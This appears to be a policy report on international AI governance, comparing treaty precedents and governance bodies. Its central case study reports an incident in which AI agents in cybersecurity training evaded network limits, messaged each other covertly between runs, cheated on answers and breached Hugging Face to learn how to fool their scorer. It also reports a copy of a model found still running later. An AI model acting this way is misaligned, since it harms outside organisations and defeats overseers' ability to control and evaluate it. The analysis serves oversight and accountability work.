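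Such rewards work only if members can take them back. A provider can close an account on a model that runs in its own data centre, but it can't take back a downloaded model or what an engineer has learned. The best-known public models may also be weak incentives, because a government has little reason to accept inspectors in return for something that is free online. Clare and colleagues point out that people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open-source models hundreds of millions of times.

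Defensive tools, such as software that finds security holes or detects new epidemics, are a safer reward for cooperation than general access to AI, which could also spread abilities useful for surveillance or biological weapons.

### What the ozone treaty did

The best precedent for combining rewards with restraint is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. It first required members to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in aerosols and refrigeration, by 1999. A country that stayed out could have enjoyed the benefits while taking over the abandoned production. Barrett explains how negotiators removed that temptation:

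1. Members restricted trade in CFCs, and in products that contained them, with countries outside the treaty.
2. The treaty took effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption.
3. From 1990, rich members paid developing countries the agreed extra cost of complying, through a fund that had raised $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote.

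Each part strengthened the others. The ratification threshold ensured that members made up a large market, so losing trade with them was a serious penalty. The payments removed poor countries' main reason to stay out. Once most countries had joined, the rest did better by joining too. Every country eventually joined the treaty, and members later extended it to almost 100 chemicals.

The obvious AI equivalent of the trade restrictions would be restrictions on advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which countries that stay out would lose access to the best chips. Providing members with computing power and training could serve the same purpose as the ozone fund.

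But the ozone negotiators had an easier task. An American government analysis estimated that the protocol's cuts would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times their cost, even if no other country acted. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's later book, adds that CFCs had fairly cheap and effective substitutes, unlike fossil fuels. This helps explain why the Kyoto Protocol on climate change did so much worse. Frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels, because its developers have no equally profitable product to switch to.

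Trade restrictions are also less effective when outsiders have large markets of their own. Members of the treaty that protects Atlantic tuna have threatened and imposed restrictions on outsiders, with limited effect. The treaty had only about 35 members, and other countries could still sell their fish at home or elsewhere. Conservation by members also left more fish for outsiders to catch. An AI agreement without the United States or China would face a similar problem, because restraint by its members would leave more of the market to the developers it most needed to restrain.

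### What nuclear bargains achieved

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accepted IAEA inspections, and the nuclear powers promised in return to share peaceful nuclear technology and pursue disarmament. Almost every country joined, partly for access to the technology and partly because of security guarantees and pressure from allies.

Two cases show the limits of such exchanges. Canada helped to spread nuclear technology by supplying India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze, which inspectors monitored, delayed the programme for about eight years, but the deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium.

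Agreements without inspection have done worse than those with it. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) reports that the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of formal verification allowed violations. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining the convention.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also caused lasting resentment because it divided countries into those allowed to keep nuclear weapons and those that were not. An AI agreement that let a few countries build the most capable models and offered everyone else training courses would invite the same complaint. India, which has never joined the treaty, would probably be among the first to object.

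The offer of peaceful technology was aimed mainly at countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* relays an argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in limiting the spread of weapons. Access to AI could similarly attract many countries that might one day host a careless developer. It would not persuade the United States or China to show restraint, because they already have the technology. Each would mainly want proof that the other was holding back too.

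## How the cases compare, and how a new body could work beside the UN

No international body could have ordered OpenAI to change anything after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and none had a right to be told about the break-in. American and European authorities could demand answers under their own laws. The founders of a new organisation would need to work out what it could add to those powers and how closely to tie it to the UN.

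### Six cases side by side

| Body | Legal basis | Members | US and China | Decision rule | Funding | Strongest power | Time from proposal to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Alliance | Treaty, in force since 2017 | 130 signatories and members | Neither; the US left in 2026 | One vote each; two-thirds on matters of substance | Voluntary; India pays nearly all running costs | Running programmes that members choose to join | About three years to the first Assembly |
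| Global Dialogue | General Assembly resolution | All UN members, with others taking part | Both | Takes no decisions | UN staff time and gifts | Publishing the co-chairs' summary | 22 months |
| Scientific Panel | General Assembly resolution | 40 experts | Two experts from each, though the US voted against the appointments | "Broad consensus" among the experts | UN staff time and gifts | Publishing findings without governments' approval | 17 months |
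| WAICO | Treaty, probably not yet in force | 38 founding members | China only | Not public | Not public | Training, and matching buyers with suppliers | Not operating after 16 months |
| Agency proposed in September 2026 | None yet | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission's president signed at launch | Neither at launch | Not specified | Not specified | Setting standards and enabling verification | No formal talks yet |
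| Safety institute network | Informal agreement | Nine countries and the EU | US only | Members choose which tests to join | Each government pays for its own institute | Joint testing, with the developer's permission if a model is unreleased | Six months |

The times for the two UN processes are counted from the adoption of the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The Panel held its first meeting online on 3 March 2026, according to the South Centre.

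The Global Dialogue is the only one of these bodies in which both the American and Chinese governments take part, and it makes no decisions. The Solar Alliance and WAICO have treaties, but the United States is not a member of either. The proposed agency would have the most useful powers for safety, but it has the least support so far.

None of the six has compulsory dues of its own. A yearly meeting can be run without them, but inspectors need salaries even in years when they displease a major donor.

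The comparison in the last column is a little unfair to the Solar Alliance. The safety institutes needed only six months because they were arranging a meeting and a joint test, while the Alliance took three years to set up an organisation that can hire staff, hold money and sign contracts.

### What happened in July 2026

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

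OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were working on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they expected the scoring software to notice. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they expected.

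Warning signs appeared well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 5 July, the security team opened an investigation into a shared software service that agents had compromised. The team blocked the route it knew about, and OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. The agents got into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July.

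Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, and said so publicly a day later.

### Who heard about it

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. It is less clear when OpenAI told the American government. The National (2026) asked the FBI, the White House's cyber office and OpenAI. The FBI declined to comment, and the other two had not replied by 23 July.

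OpenAI did inform the AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, about the incident. The act required this incident to be reported, but future incidents may not have to be, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026). Companies must report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the law does not make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be, as Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* explains. The European Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a separate incident known as "RubyGems".

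Australia's experience was worse. An OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June, and the public learned of it 97 days later, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it. The portal held only aggregate data, but Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

None of the six arrangements would have closed these gaps. Delegates to the Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July while OpenAI was dealing with the compromised service, and had no way of knowing about it. WAICO's founders signed their agreement on the day Hugging Face made its public disclosure. The Solar Alliance's National Focal Points tell one another about their solar power needs, so an AI version would have to add a separate duty to report accidents. The safety institutes can pass on warnings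 informally, but only about what a developer has told one of them.

The September call's plan for governments to share incident reports depends, like the US–China channel, on companies first telling their governments about incidents. Even inside OpenAI, the leaders handling the July breach did not know about the agents' message board or understand why the agents' contacts with one another mattered. A domestic reporting law would therefore need to cover early warning signs like these as well as confirmed break-ins.

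### Who could investigate

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a Senate subcommittee and a group of state attorneys general are investigating the OpenAI security incident, and Alabama, California, Florida and Montana have each acted on their own, according to Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. A coalition of AI policy and safety leaders also asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation supported by outside auditors, MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

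The EU's AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It asked after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The Anthropic case concerns a model that got into three outside organisations.

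The most detailed outside account came from METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research. They read about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. METR called this an excellent precedent, and it is much more than outsiders usually get. But OpenAI had asked for the study and limited it to 7–13 July. Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first warning in May to 29 July, when a last copy of a model was found still running, so METR and Redwood examined about a ninth of that period. METR also acknowledges that its report did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation.

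The UN's Scientific Panel had to rely on this study and on the two companies' disclosures. As things stand, none of the other five could have done better. An agency with a treaty right to see records could have asked why no one acted on the May warning and who decided to restart the tests in July. That would be its main contribution, if the United States had joined and accepted such a right.

### Who could require a change

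OpenAI mostly chose its own remedies. It isolated the model responsible, delayed some training and extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

These may be good measures, but the same company can relax them. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had earlier versions of this monitoring for much of its other work but did not run them on these tests. A binding standard covering internal tests could therefore have made a difference without requiring new technology.

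American courts and the FTC can impose binding orders on a company that has broken the law. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026 and can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and an internal research model led this attack. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part. It is now on sale, which may make the EU's case easier.

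The September proposal has a gap here too. Its signatories want companies to test models before deployment, but these agents escaped during a test. Requiring more tests for dangerous abilities alone would create more chances for this kind of accident, so the agency would also need standards for containing models during tests. Even with those standards, the agency's proposed power is to convene states once a model crosses a threshold. The states would still have to decide what to do, and only the United States could readily enforce their decision on a company in San Francisco.

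### Misaligned agents or careless managers

People disagree about what went wrong, and the answer affects what an international body should examine. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the Panel for treating the attack mainly as a failure of the model's alignment and sidelining the company's liability. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents. They point out that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules for some tests, and that staff saw an alert in June and decided not to stop the run.

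OpenAI's findings support both views. In some tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary instructions and software, which suggests that management decisions mattered a lot. But unauthorised communication between agents became more common as training went on, without anyone intending it. Better managers would have stopped this attack sooner, but the model would still have learned unwanted behaviour.

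An agency could audit a developer's procedures, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators, and at the same time collect evidence about how training produces unwanted behaviour. If it only tested models, it would miss the decision to restart the tests on 7 July.

### One central body or several

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp set out the main arguments in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), drawing on the history of other international regimes. A central organisation can have more political weight than scattered forums. It is also cheaper for governments, which send one delegation instead of several, and it can keep rules on related subjects consistent.

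However, a large organisation may be slow to act and hard to reform, and it faces a trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that much depends on the design, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than leaving governance fragmented.

An AI agency could also be captured, meaning that it comes to serve those it is supposed to supervise. Few people outside the leading developers understand frontier models well, so the agency would hire from these companies and depend on them for information. If there were several bodies, a company would have to win over more than one, but small bodies with little money may be easier to capture.

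Having many forums lets governments "forum shop", or take an issue wherever they expect the best result. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries were unhappy with the UN's intellectual property organisation, so they moved the subject into trade negotiations. They got stronger rules, backed by trade sanctions, over the objections of many developing countries. A government that disliked an agency's AI safety standard might similarly promote a weaker one through WAICO and say its companies complied with international rules.

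Two more recent analyses start from the fact that AI governance is already fragmented, and neither calls for a single agency with authority over everything. The South Centre argued in May 2026 that overlapping forums have in some cases marginalised developing countries' priorities, and that the Global Digital Compact offers the most viable way to bring the work together. In October, the Center on International Cooperation described AI governance as moving at three scales: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow US–China deal, and the UN's universal processes, where the first two might eventually meet.

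The July incident suggests dividing the work by function. Incident reports are more useful in one place, where patterns across companies and countries are easier to see. Investigations benefit from several independent investigators. If the FTC drops its inquiry, California can continue, and the EU can ask questions that American politicians would rather avoid. Parallel investigations take up companies' time and may produce contradictory demands, but that is acceptable after a serious accident.

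### Kazakhstan's two signatures

On 16 July, Kazakhstan was among the first countries to sign WAICO's agreement, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Nine weeks later, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, signed the call for a standard-setting agency, according to the list on the Finnish president's website.

Overlaps like this are common. South Africa has also backed both. Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the OECD's partnership on AI. Five of the safety institute network's ten founding members support the September call, if the European Commission's signature counts for the EU. AI governance has evidently not split into two closed blocs.

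Kazakhstan's two signatures are encouraging for anyone who wants several bodies to work together, but they are limited evidence because neither has required much of the country so far. WAICO has no programmes and the agency does not exist.

Binding rules would be harder to reconcile. If the agency required outside evaluators and WAICO accepted a company's own tests, Kazakhstan could satisfy both by using outside evaluators. But if the agency required members to share detailed test data and WAICO told them to keep it within their borders, Kazakhstan would have to choose between them. Countries that belong to both could help prevent such conflicts by pressing now for a single incident-reporting format and one set of test methods, before either organisation has its own system.

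### Three ways to link a new body to the UN

| Route | Votes | Money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised or related agency | States ratify a founding treaty, and the General Assembly approves an agreement with the UN | Usually compulsory contributions; the IAEA's regular budget is roughly €400 million a year | The IAEA took about three and a half years, from Eisenhower's proposal in December 1953 to July 1957 |
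| Independent treaty body that reports to the General Assembly | States ratify a founding treaty; the Assembly's approval can come later | Whatever the founders agree; the chemical weapons inspectorate costs roughly €80 million a year | The chemical weapons treaty took over four years from signature to entry into force, after more than a decade of talks |
| Coalition that feeds the Global Dialogue | None at the UN | Members' own staff costs | About five months, to be ready for the session in May 2027 |

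#### A specialised or related agency

A specialised agency such as ICAO has its own treaty, members and budget. It joins the UN system through an agreement with the Economic and Social Council, a UN body of 54 elected states, and the General Assembly must then approve the agreement. A related agency has a similar but looser arrangement. The IAEA, for example, made its agreement directly with the General Assembly and can also report to the Security Council.

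Neither the Economic and Social Council nor the Assembly gives any country a veto, so the United States could not block such an agreement on its own, but it could decline to join the agency. The IAEA's statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, so that the organisation would not start without key countries. An AI treaty could likewise require ratification by at least one of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. That would prevent the agency from opening without either of them, but it would also let the two countries block it by both refusing to ratify.

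*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. The link to the Security Council fits that suggestion, and would be most useful against a country with neither a veto nor a powerful ally on the Council.

#### An independent treaty body

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants, opened in 1997 and signed its agreement with the UN in 2000. The UN now lists it as a related organisation, so the first two routes differ partly in timing. The founders of a new body can start work under their own rules and negotiate an agreement with the UN later.

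The link to the UN can also be very light. The General Assembly made the Solar Alliance an observer in December 2021, which lets it attend and speak but not vote. An AI body could have the same status and agree to present an annual report. Governments could question the report but not give the body orders. If WAICO accepted the same arrangement, both organisations would have to explain any conflicting standards to the same audience.

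Money is the main problem. A small agency employing 200 people at an average full cost of $250,000 each would need $50 million a year before paying for any computing power. That is more than four times what the Solar Alliance received from its members in 2025. The UN's scale of contributions assigns about 22 per cent to the United States and 20 per cent to China. If an agency used that scale and neither country joined, the remaining members would each have to pay about 70 per cent more.

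Help for poorer countries would cost much more. According to the South Centre, Guterres has asked for $3 billion for a Global Fund for AI, well over 100 times what the Solar Alliance has raised for its programmes. Keeping the fund's accounts separate would be safer, so that a shortage of development money does not leave the inspectors unpaid.

#### A coalition that feeds the Dialogue

The third route needs no treaty. The countries behind the September call, which other countries can still join, could agree on a format for reporting incidents, try it out for a few months and present the results in New York in May 2027. The safety institutes could do the same with their test methods. The Scientific Panel could use the results as evidence, and countries outside the coalition could adopt whichever parts they liked.

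The weakness is that nobody has to respond to the coalition's work. The co-chairs could give it a single sentence in their summary, and the UN's review in September 2027 could end the Dialogue. A coalition should therefore produce work that its members can use even without the UN, such as a common incident format.

Starting with a voluntary coalition does not rule out the other routes. The Solar Alliance worked through a steering committee before its treaty took effect. An AI coalition could begin with reporting and test methods, then negotiate a treaty once it knew which rules worked. Governments might, however, settle for the voluntary version and never negotiate the treaty.

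### What consensus costs

The voting rule can matter more than the legal form. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. Its members act by consensus, so any one member can hold up a decision. They took 13 years to agree that experts should start drafting rules, and did so on 21 November 2026 (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The experts have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. If talks on frontier AI took as long, drafting would begin in 2039.

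Most governments wanted to move faster. In December 2024 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. But consensus kept the United States, Russia and China in the talks, and rules without them would not cover some of the main developers of these weapons. Whether keeping them justified 13 years of talks depends on what the experts now produce.

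The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, took a quicker path through the UN. The General Assembly began the process in December 2006. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at what was meant to be the final conference. Supporters also turned to forum shopping, and saved years of work by taking the text to the Assembly, where three governments could not block it. The Assembly adopted the treaty within a week by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, and it came into force in December 2014.

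The vote did not bring in every large arms exporter. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and Russia never signed. China abstained in 2013 but joined in 2020, so a country that stays out at first may join later.

Supporters of an AI agency could ask the Assembly for a similar negotiating mandate, under which governments would seek consensus until a fixed date and could then adopt the text by a two-thirds majority. Reluctant governments would then gain less by stalling. A text adopted by vote could still set a containment standard or a format for incident reports, and American companies might follow it to keep foreign customers. Inspectors would still need the US government's consent to visit a laboratory in California.
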